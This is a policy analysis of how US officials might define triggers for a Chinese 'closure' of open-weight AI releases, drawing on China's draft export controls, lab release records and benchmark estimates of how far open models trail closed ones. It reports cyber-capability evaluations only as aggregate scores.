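People who expect China to "go closed" may mean a law, a licensing system, a longer wait for weights or one company's change of plan. An outsider could confirm some of these within hours and others only after months. A trigger therefore has to specify the event it depends on and the evidence that would prove it happened. China's draft export controls of October 2026 are a useful test case because they raised fears of a closure while Chinese labs kept publishing.

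### Six events that could count as a closure

| Event | What an outsider can check | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The government bans the release of some models | The text of the ban, if the government publishes it | The same day |
| The government requires a license | The text of the rule, but not applications or refusals | The same day for the rule, months for its effects |
| A company publishes weights some time after launching the model | The two dates | Once the weights appear or a deadline passes |
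| A company publishes a weaker model and keeps its best one | Test results for both, if the company sells access to the better one | Within weeks, or never if the better model stays inside the company |
| A company publishes weights on stricter terms | The license text | The same day |
| One company stops publishing | The missing weights of its new models | After several launches, unless the company announces the change |

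A ban is easy to verify only if the government publishes it. Webster points out that the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights by legal or other means. If it privately instructed a few executives, outsiders would see only that expected models had not appeared, which is also what they would see if a company decided on its own to stop.

A trigger should not depend on why a model is missing. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes a run of closed releases in spring 2026 to the labs' need to make money. That explanation is plausible, but a US agency could not prove it and would not need to, because users who can't download a model are in the same position whatever the reason. The agency can classify what has happened using published rules, release dates and the model files themselves.

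Delays are harder to classify, because a delayed release looks the same as a withheld one until the weights come out. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It released the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone who checked between those dates would have found a Chinese flagship model without public weights.

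A twelve-day delay makes no practical difference, but a long delay can cause much of the harm that a closure would. In the earlier example, where an equally capable foreign model appeared after five months, the marginal harm would rise from $50 million to $110 million if Chinese labs waited another six months. A definition of closure therefore needs a maximum delay, after which a late release counts as no release.

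A company can also publish a model and keep a better one closed. ChinaTalk reports that Baidu has released older generations of its ERNIE models while offering ERNIE 5.0 only as a service. Anyone can test both to see what Baidu has held back, but outsiders could not make that comparison if a lab used its best model only internally.

Stricter license terms are the easiest change to detect, but whether they matter depends on the trigger's purpose. Stanford HAI describes openness as a gradient with many kinds of license. If a Chinese lab released its next flagship under a license that forbade use outside China, a hospital elsewhere would have to stay with the previous version, while a criminal would ignore the license. The change should therefore count as a closure if the trigger is meant to promote American models, but not if it is meant to restrict them.

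### What Announcement No. 48 would control

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, a proposal to expand the country's catalog of controlled technologies. Companies may not export the technologies on the catalog's prohibited list and need a license to export those on its restricted list. The proposal would add 40 technologies. The 23 that concern AI cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing.

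The 40 additions consist of 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions, according to *The Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalog*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026). The ministry would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would restrict, but not prohibit, exports of technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities.

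Details of the rules for large models come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarizes the post. The ministry would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. It would restrict models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, whatever their size. Other models would fall under the restriction if they met any of these tests:

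- training compute above 10^26 operations
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten models in the world

DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also describes top-ranked models as a target.

The size and compute tests can give different answers for the same model. Engineers estimate training compute, C, from the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), N, and the number of tokens in its training, D:

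C ≈ 6 × N × D

Many large Chinese models use an architecture called mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Open-Source Large Models Reach a New Height in Parameter Count* (2026). Imagine a model of that size that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 36 trillion tokens. (The first number is invented, and the second is what People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives for a Southeast Asian model built on Alibaba's Qwen.) Its training compute is:

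6 × (50 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

This is about a ninth of the compute limit, although the model is well over the size limit. To reach 10^26 operations with the same training data, it would need about 460 billion parameters per token.

Outsiders could check a published model's size by counting the parameters in its files, but they could estimate compute only if the developer disclosed how much data it used. The ranking test depends on which leaderboard the ministry chooses, and an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten when better ones appear. That may suit the ministry, which says it will remove technologies from the catalog as they fall behind, but it would not suit a US trigger that must give the same result to everyone who checks.

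### How the draft treats open releases

Under the draft, a company that wanted to publish the weights of a restricted model would receive an automatic license. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Propose to Prohibit or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) said that such exports could for the most part go ahead as soon as the company reported them. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so they would not affect models that Chinese companies published before the draft.

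A company also wouldn't need a license to let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the model itself would stay in China. The same exemption covers lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. But installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. A Chinese company that installed the model in its own cloud abroad could get an automatic license.

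These exemptions matter when classifying the draft because most foreigners who use Chinese AI through a service would notice no change even if officials later stopped every open release. A trigger based on foreigners' general access to Chinese AI would miss that closure, so the trigger has to track downloadable weights.

As written, Announcement No. 48 bans a few sensitive technologies and sets a licensing rule that would be close to a formality for most open releases. The automatic license presumably would not help a developer whose model was on the prohibited list. Outsiders could read that list but could rarely tell which models it covered, because developers seldom publish their training data.

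The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not shutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it can. Whether or not officials meant to send that message, the draft would let them stop the flow legally by removing the automatic license for open releases, without changing the rest of the catalog. An observer should therefore check first whether the final version keeps this license, and then whether it moves any model to the prohibited list because of its capability rather than its training data or purpose.

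### The registration requirement already in force

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. From October 16 until the revised catalog comes into force, companies must register on a ministry website before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement also covers exports they had begun but not finished. They must name the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected value.

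The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses one for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The list does not include open-weight releases, but publishing weights under a license that anyone in the world can use looks like licensing a technology for use abroad. The form is poorly suited to such releases because a company that publishes weights can't name everyone who will download them.

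Companies decide for themselves whether the requirement covers their technology. The ministry has not said it will publish the registrations, so outsiders cannot count them or find out whether it has delayed any. Their information comes from the Yuyuan Tantian post of October 22, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had completed registration and could release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. If the post is accurate, both finished the process within six days.

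The post is some evidence that registration was not blocking releases, though it comes from an account with an official connection. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. Moonshot published the model's weights 19 days after the registration requirement began, though no one seems to have reported whether it registered. People's Daily calls the model the largest open-source model in the world, so it presumably exceeds K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, which is already above the draft's limit of 2 trillion.

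The comment period closed on November 15, and the ministry does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* recounts that the ministry put an earlier revision of the same catalog out for comment on January 2, 2025. The ministry completed that revision in July 2025. At the same pace, the new catalog would become final around April 2027. One precedent is not enough for a forecast, but it shows that the lack of a final version three weeks after the deadline means little.

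### What Chinese labs released and withheld

Chinese labs have never published the weights of all their models. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, other labs spent the year trying to match its impact with their own open models, according to ChinaTalk. But that same year, Alibaba offered two of its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as services.

In spring 2026 Chinese labs seemed to shift toward closed models. Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni without publishing their weights, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Tencent's flagship language models were also closed. ChinaTalk concluded that Chinese labs could no longer afford to give away their best work and doubted that the government would pay them to continue. A reader replied that this was the first sign of a slow transition to a mixture of open and closed models that might take years.

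That reader's view has held up better so far, because the labs that had worried observers in the spring were publishing strong models again within two quarters. By early July, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 with open weights. Shen (2026) reported in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* that it was the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed the same month, and DeepSeek had openly released V4 by mid-August. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 was on Hedlin's September list of leading open-weight models.

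Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Reuters repeated this in its October story on the draft, which AsiaOne carried as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported on July 21 that the commerce ministry was leading consultations with AI and chip companies about tighter export controls.

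These talks produced nothing that outsiders could verify at the time. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* noted no published regulation, only reported meetings and an unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The reports gave outsiders about three months' warning of the October draft, but they were a poor guide to releases, since K3 came out in the same month.

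Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the middle of the month but kept its weights private, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba also kept Max models closed in 2025, so this is weak evidence of a change. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised Moonshot's release on November 27, but its article is no better as evidence of future policy than the reports of private talks.

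### Three possible triggers

The record contains no lasting end to open releases, so a trigger for foreign closure should not have fired by early December 2026. Here is how three possible wordings would have done:

| Condition | When it would have fired | Was this right? |
|---|---|---|
| Any official restriction on releasing models | October 16, 2026 | No, because major releases continued |
| No open release within six months of the country's best closed model | It would not have fired | Yes, if an open release has to match the closed model |
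| Two of the top four labs withhold their flagships for two quarters | It depends on which labs are the top four | Yes for the four labs best known for open models, probably not for the four largest companies |

#### Any official restriction

The registration requirement is official, covers advanced models and applies before companies export them. Under its plain meaning, the trigger would have fired on the day of the announcement. Any limit on American releases tied to the trigger would then have been in effect while Moonshot was publishing the largest open-weight model in the world.

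Lawyers could also argue for other dates. A company that only has to register is still free to export, so they might say that no restriction exists until the final catalog requires a license. They might also say that an automatic license doesn't restrict anything, in which case the trigger would not fire until the ministry refused an application, and outsiders might never learn of a refusal. A loose reading might instead find an official restriction older than any of these models, because China has revised its export catalog repeatedly since 2001.

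A narrower wording would count only a published rule that bans open release of a general-purpose model because of its capability, or that requires a release license officials can refuse. Announcement No. 48 does not clearly qualify. The final catalog would qualify if the ministry dropped the automatic license for open releases.

#### No open release within six months of the best closed model

This wording should require the open model to perform about as well as the closed one. If any open release counts, a lab could meet the test by publishing a small model for phones, and the trigger would almost never fire. The wording should also say "within six months after" the closed model's launch, because "within six months of" could mean before or after.

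With these changes, the trigger would have handled the spring of 2026 correctly. Qwen3.6-Plus would have started a waiting period lasting until autumn. GLM-5.2 came out by early July and had presumably overtaken it on leading benchmarks, since it was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on them. The trigger therefore would not have fired, even though two important labs had recently closed some of their models.

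If Qwen4-Max was China's best closed model in mid-November, it would have started a new clock then. The trigger would fire in mid-May 2027 unless a Chinese lab released the weights of an equally capable model before that date. Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be as capable, but someone would have to test both models to find out.

This wording is weak because a closed model must be visible to outsiders before it can start the clock. If Chinese labs kept their strongest models for internal use, outsiders would keep comparing open models with an old closed one and might conclude that nothing had changed. Models launched only inside China are less of a problem, because an agency could count domestic launches and arrange to test the models there. No wording based on public evidence will work for models that labs never launch.

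#### Two of the top four labs withholding their flagships

Suppose the four labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. In spring 2026, Alibaba and Z.ai launched closed models, so half the list could have counted as withholding. But Z.ai published GLM-5.2 within two quarters, which would have stopped the count. Even if Alibaba had withheld a better model than Qwen3.8 all summer, it would have been only one lab out of four, so the trigger would not have fired.

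Officials could instead have picked the largest technology companies, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Tencent and Baidu already had closed flagship models in the spring. If they kept those models closed for two more quarters, the trigger would have fired by the autumn, despite the open releases from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Because the wording leaves the choice of companies open, the same events could have produced opposite results.

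Officials could fix the list of labs in advance, but AI companies rise and fall quickly. DeepSeek, for example, was little known abroad before it released R1. If officials instead updated the list, they would have to rank labs by their best models, whether open or closed. If they ranked only open models, a lab that stopped releasing them would soon drop off the list and no longer count toward the trigger.

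The term "flagship" is also open to dispute. Alibaba sells models under the names Max, Plus and Omni, and a company could call whichever model it publishes its flagship. A safer definition is the highest-scoring general-purpose model that the lab offers to customers. Under that definition, however, a lab that published only a model almost as good would count as withholding its flagship, even though an attacker or a hospital might hardly notice the difference.

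### How these triggers would handle a real closure

No closure has happened yet, so past releases can show whether a wording would have raised a false alarm, but not whether it would trigger late or not at all after a real closure. Imagined cases can partly test for those failures. The table below uses the corrected version of the second wording, and the list of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai for the third wording. It ignores the false alarm of October 2026, and assumes that Qwen4-Max is China's best closed model in January 2027 and that no Chinese open model has matched it by then.

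| Imagined event | Any official restriction | No equal open release within six months | Two of four labs for two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| On January 1, 2027, China publishes a ban on releasing its most capable models | January 1 | Mid-May | End of June |
| On January 1, officials privately tell every lab to stop | Does not fire | Mid-May | End of June |
| From January 1, three labs stop by choice, while Moonshot soon publishes models as good as any closed Chinese one | Does not fire | Does not fire | End of June |

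The first wording reacts immediately to a public ban and misses a private one completely. The other two catch both, but only after months.

The second and third wordings give different results when Moonshot is the only one of the four labs that keeps publishing. Foreign users would still have a supplier of top Chinese models, and a foreign model would still soon match an American release. The second wording would correctly not be triggered, while the third would give a false alarm. However, Moonshot's position would be fragile, and an agency might want to know that three of the four main suppliers had stopped publishing, even if it was too early to act.

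Waiting until May or June would do less harm to a limit on American releases than to an effort to promote American models. Few American models would be far more capable than the published Chinese ones at first, so a late limit would miss few of them. Promotion would be harder to start late because labs need months to train a replacement, and foreign users would already be looking for one.

A published ban on open releases would justify testing models and preparing support for American developers. Before imposing a limit, officials should also wait for evidence that equally capable open models have stopped appearing. Z.ai launched a closed model in spring 2026 but released a leading open model by early July, so officials who waited only a few weeks would have mistaken an ordinary gap between releases for a closure.

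## Measuring the gap between open and closed models

If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models, downloadable models would start to fall behind those available only through a service. Officials could therefore set a trigger for when open-weight models trail closed ones by a certain amount, such as nine months, without having to list labs or judge Beijing's intentions. This would require different evaluators to measure the gap in roughly the same way, which they do not yet do. In 2026, estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models ranged from about two months to eight.

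### Three gaps that a rule could mean

The open-closed gap is how far the world's best open-weight model trails the world's best closed model. A wider gap can look reassuring because dangerous abilities would take longer to reach people who download models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, treats this gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix weaknesses before attackers get a similarly capable model without the safeguards.

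A wider gap can also look alarming, because a company that published a model as good as the best closed ones would give attackers its abilities much sooner than they would otherwise get them. Under the earlier harm formula, such a release would be 2.4 times as damaging if the gap grew from five months to twelve.

The two readings are compatible. When the gap is wide, the open models already published pose less danger, but any single new release near the frontier poses more. A wide gap therefore supports limiting only near-frontier releases.

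Officials also cannot tell what caused the gap to widen just by measuring it. In April 2026, two closed American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. If open labs take unusually long to match them, the gap will widen even though no Chinese company has changed its release policy.

A rule could instead compare the best American open-weight model with the best Chinese one. The most important fact about this US-China open gap is which country is ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leaders on December 3, 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had concluded in a joint report that no American open-weight model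 was both good enough and cheap enough to compete with the Chinese ones.

If China's lead grew, a limit on American releases would protect even fewer people, and the case for subsidizing American models would get stronger. A limit would start to have an effect if American models took a growing lead, because the best models available to download would then be American. The gap would shift that way if Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, since the best Chinese open score would stop rising.

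The withholding gap, between China's best closed model and its best open one, comes closest to measuring a closure. It was roughly zero in spring 2026. In data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 150.2, while Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, published the same day, scored 151.6. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max had also scored slightly below an open Qwen model published two months earlier. The margins of error are much larger than these differences, but foreign users evidently lost little when Alibaba kept those models closed.

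A withholding gap that appeared and persisted would be good evidence that Chinese labs were keeping back their best work, and progress at American labs would not affect the gap. However, no one seems to publish regular measurements of it, and any measurement can only cover models that Chinese companies let outsiders use.

### How researchers turn scores into months

Researchers compute an open-weight model's lag by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026. The first closed model to score at least as high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, so the lag at release was 64 days.

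By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by one day each day and falls only when someone publishes a stronger open model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. Suppose an open lab publishes a model every four months and each is two months behind at release. The lag then climbs from two months to six before each new release, and averages four. If a rule doesn't define "the gap", the term could mean the lag at release, the lag today or the average.

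The rule also has to define when an open model matches a closed one. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than it. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch AI redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these trials. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months, using the same data, when Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than that of the closed model's.

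Some researchers report the gap in points. Epoch AI's average for that period was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), which uses a different scale, put the best open models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April. If a closed lab releases a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the gap in months doesn't, because it is counted from the date closed models reached the open model's score. If neither closed nor open labs released anything for half a year, the gap would grow by six months but stay the same in points. Officials who want early warning of a sudden advance at the frontier would have to watch points as well.

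Researchers can convert one into the other if they know how fast models improve. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is the time closed models need to grow by that factor:

log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

All these numbers are less exact than they look, for two reasons. First, lags are measured from the release dates of only a few closed models, so a small change in an open model's score can match it to a closed model released months earlier or later. Second, many tests are too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of mathematics problems, compared with 100 percent for GPT-5.5 and 97.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. But on a harder programming test, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high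 as GLM-5.2.

### The newest estimates for cyber abilities

AISI tested two candidates for the most cyber-capable open model, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The tasks ranged from those suited to a technical person with little security experience to those suited to an expert with ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

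AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber tasks.

AISI's range of four to seven months combines the results of two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model that has the hacking skill for the next step may still stall if it loses track of a long plan. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its setup for them. For open models released between January and September 2025, it estimated a gap of six to ten months.

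Kimi K3 came out too late for that study. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. In another test, models tried to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

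In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to estimate that the best open model, GLM-5.3, trailed closed models by six to seven months. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the closed frontier at 171 and cautioned that some scores come from only a few tests. Barry's estimate is higher than the middle of AISI's range, but Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap widened over the summer.

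Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Closes In Right Behind the US*, reported a third ranking, in which Artificial Analysis placed a DeepSeek model second in the world on cybersecurity and first among open models. Within the same month, two evaluators disagreed about which open model was best at cyber tasks and apparently about whether the best open model was far behind.

### The newest estimates for general ability

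CAISI, the US government's testing center, compares Chinese models with American ones. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, each plus or minus about 28. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months old, and in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months old.

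These results approximate the open-closed gap only because the best Chinese models CAISI tested were open. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models' weights, CAISI could keep reporting a Chinese lag of six or eight months based on closed models, while the best downloadable model fell further behind. A trigger that relied on CAISI's series would need a separate measure of the lag for open-weight models.

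Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists general estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, starting at three months in October 2025 and rising to four in May 2026. In September, Epoch AI tested visual reasoning by asking models about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, and open models were about seven months behind.

In Raschka's comparison, which is the most recent, Kimi K3.1 Pro (the leading Chinese open model) is 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo (the leading American one) is 177 days behind. Closed models therefore took about three months to get from Ergo's score to Kimi's. This does not predict how long an American open model will take to match Kimi.

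### Why the estimates disagree

The differences are easiest to see when several evaluators have measured the same model. The table adds two sources that give shorter lags: developers' comparisons of their own models with rivals at launch, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which computed lags from Artificial Analysis's general index.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
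| Developer's own choice of tests | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, from AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, from AISI | More than 7 months | Almost 7 months |
| General ability, from CAISI | 8 months | 6 months |

Much of the spread seems to come from public tests, because labs can practice on the questions or train on similar data. On a public test of software repairs, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The wider gap may instead arise because the private test is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. But CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one public test and had committed to its set of tests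 beforehand, so neither a faulty setup nor a selective choice of tests explains the eight-month figure.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Epoch AI also thinks its own four-month estimate of the lag may be too low, plausibly because open labs tune their models more aggressively for public benchmarks.

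Researchers disagree even on whether the gap has grown or shrunk since early 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. yaroslavvb estimates that it was close to its widest in December 2024, at almost ten months, and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. Part of the problem is that questions that separated models in 2024 may now be trivial for all of them. SemiAnalysis therefore scored each generation of models on tests from its own time, which avoids this problem but makes it harder to compare one year with another.

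Extending a trend line is even riskier. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* drew one through the scores on a general index and projected that open models would catch up with closed ones on December 3, 2026. The same post reported that the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind.

### What the scores leave out

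All these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public or an evaluator gets access to it. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in March and releases it in September, and an open model matches it in October. The measured lag is one month, but the real lag is seven. If closed labs began to hold their best models back for longer, the measured gap would shrink while the real one stayed the same. A trigger that requires a wide gap might then not activate. Government evaluators could correct for this if labs gave them early access, but outsiders could not check the result.

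General scores can also hide a specific danger or suggest one that doesn't exist. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. But it did not gain full control in any of the 41 Chrome cases. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on American models' answers. That could explain the weakness, because those models' guardrails block many hacking requests and would leave few such answers to copy.

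The difference between general and cyber ability in Moonshot's next model was deliberate. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a further-trained version of K3. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data. That cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October. K3 had scored 33 percent.

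Without the filter, then, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and the filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Hacking draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve, so leaving out the attack material could have only a limited effect. Someone who downloads the weights can also train the model on what Moonshot left out.

The filter creates a problem for a trigger whichever score officials choose. On a general index, a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one would probably show nearly the same lag, so officials would miss a real safety measure. On a hacking test, filtering by every Chinese lab would widen the gap even if they all kept publishing. A closure trigger tied to that test could then restrict American developers because Chinese releases had become safer.

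A lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the open model is. In October, when GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by six to seven months, researchers at Epoch AI used it to turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. If closed models improve quickly, an open model can be far behind them and still be used to do serious damage.

### A nine-month threshold

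Suppose a rule limits American releases once open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by more than nine months. Assume the true lag is 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range, and that an agency measures it every quarter. How often would measurement error alone set off the trigger?

The answer depends on how much the readings scatter, which AISI's range does not show. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that each quarter's error is independent of the last, and that a given share of all readings fall between four and seven months.

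| Share of readings between 4 and 7 months | Typical error (standard deviation) | Chance that one reading exceeds 9 months | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.9 months | 0.006 percent | 0.02 percent |
| About two-thirds | 1.5 months | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| Half | 2.2 months | 6 percent | 21 percent |

In the middle row, the agency would get a false alarm about once every 25 years, which most officials could probably accept. In the bottom row, it would get one about once every five years.

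The choice of test matters more than random error. If the agency used a method that put the same models eight months behind, as CAISI did with V4 Pro, a typical error of 1.5 months would push a quarter of readings over the threshold, and the chance of an alarm within a year would be 69 percent. On private tests like those in *How far behind are open models?*, where the lag was eight to ten months, the trigger might already have fired. Anyone who wanted to impose or avoid a limit could get that result by choosing the test.

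Even without any measurement error, the trigger could also go off because the lag grows each day until a better open model is released. On AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from November 24, 2025. Measured daily, the lag would have passed nine months on August 24, 2026, unless a better open model arrived first. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which got further on the same network, by July 27, but a one-month delay would have been enough to cause a false alarm.

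A nine-month trigger based on yaroslavvb's index would have been in effect in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 came out 9.8 months behind closed models. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, which Raschka puts 130 days behind on a related index.

The agency could reduce false alarms by fixing the tests in advance, measuring the lag at release and requiring two readings in a row above nine months. With a typical error of 1.5 months, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 100 for a single reading and about 1 in 10,000 for two consecutive readings, provided their errors are independent. They would not be independent if the test itself were flawed, because the flaw would affect both readings. Requiring a second reading also adds a quarter's delay, and if the true lag had grown to ten months, both readings would exceed nine only 56 percent of the time. While waiting for the second reading, the agency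 could measure the withholding gap to help determine whether Chinese labs were keeping back better models or had fallen behind.

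## Choosing the measure held in reserve and its legal basis

When a trigger fires, the next powerful American open-weight release may be only weeks away, so officials need a measure that can start quickly and that a court will uphold. Such a measure is hard to find. In June 2026 the Commerce Department caused two closed models to go offline worldwide within hours, but on doubtful legal grounds. A new law would be easier to defend in court, but Congress could take years to pass it.

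### Five measures, from lightest to heaviest

The lightest measure is a notice requirement. A developer would tell an agency, perhaps 30 days before publishing weights, what the model can do and how the company tested it. Notice alone would not block a release, but officials could warn the owners of vulnerable systems or ask the company to wait. For a developer that already tests its models, the added work would be mostly paperwork.

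The burden would be much heavier if everyone who modifies a model had to give notice. An agency that spent an hour on each of the more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen would need about 100 people working full time for a year. A workable rule would exempt most fine-tuned versions, so it would miss the few that someone has made more dangerous.

Pre-release review adds testing by the government or an approved evaluator. Officials could discover a dangerous ability while the weights were still private, but they could prevent the release only if the developer agreed or the law gave them that power. Reviewers could test the model as an attacker would use it, after fine-tuning has removed its refusals. This would answer the objection some people raise that review is pointless for open models because users can strip out the safeguards afterward. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s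 AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. That is true but a weaker answer, because the provider of a closed model can respond when it happens.

Review also takes time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published it. An American model equally close to the frontier would have been 94 days behind after a 30-day review and 154 days after a 90-day one. A large company could run the government's tests itself beforehand, but a small one might not be able to, especially if the tests were classified and nobody on its staff had a security clearance.

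In a delayed or staged release, the developer withholds the weights for a set period. It might sell access through a service or share the weights with vetted researchers, then publish them six months later. Defenders could use that time to fix flaws the model can find. Researchers outside the vetted group would have to wait, and a small lab without a hosting business would earn nothing from the model in the meantime.

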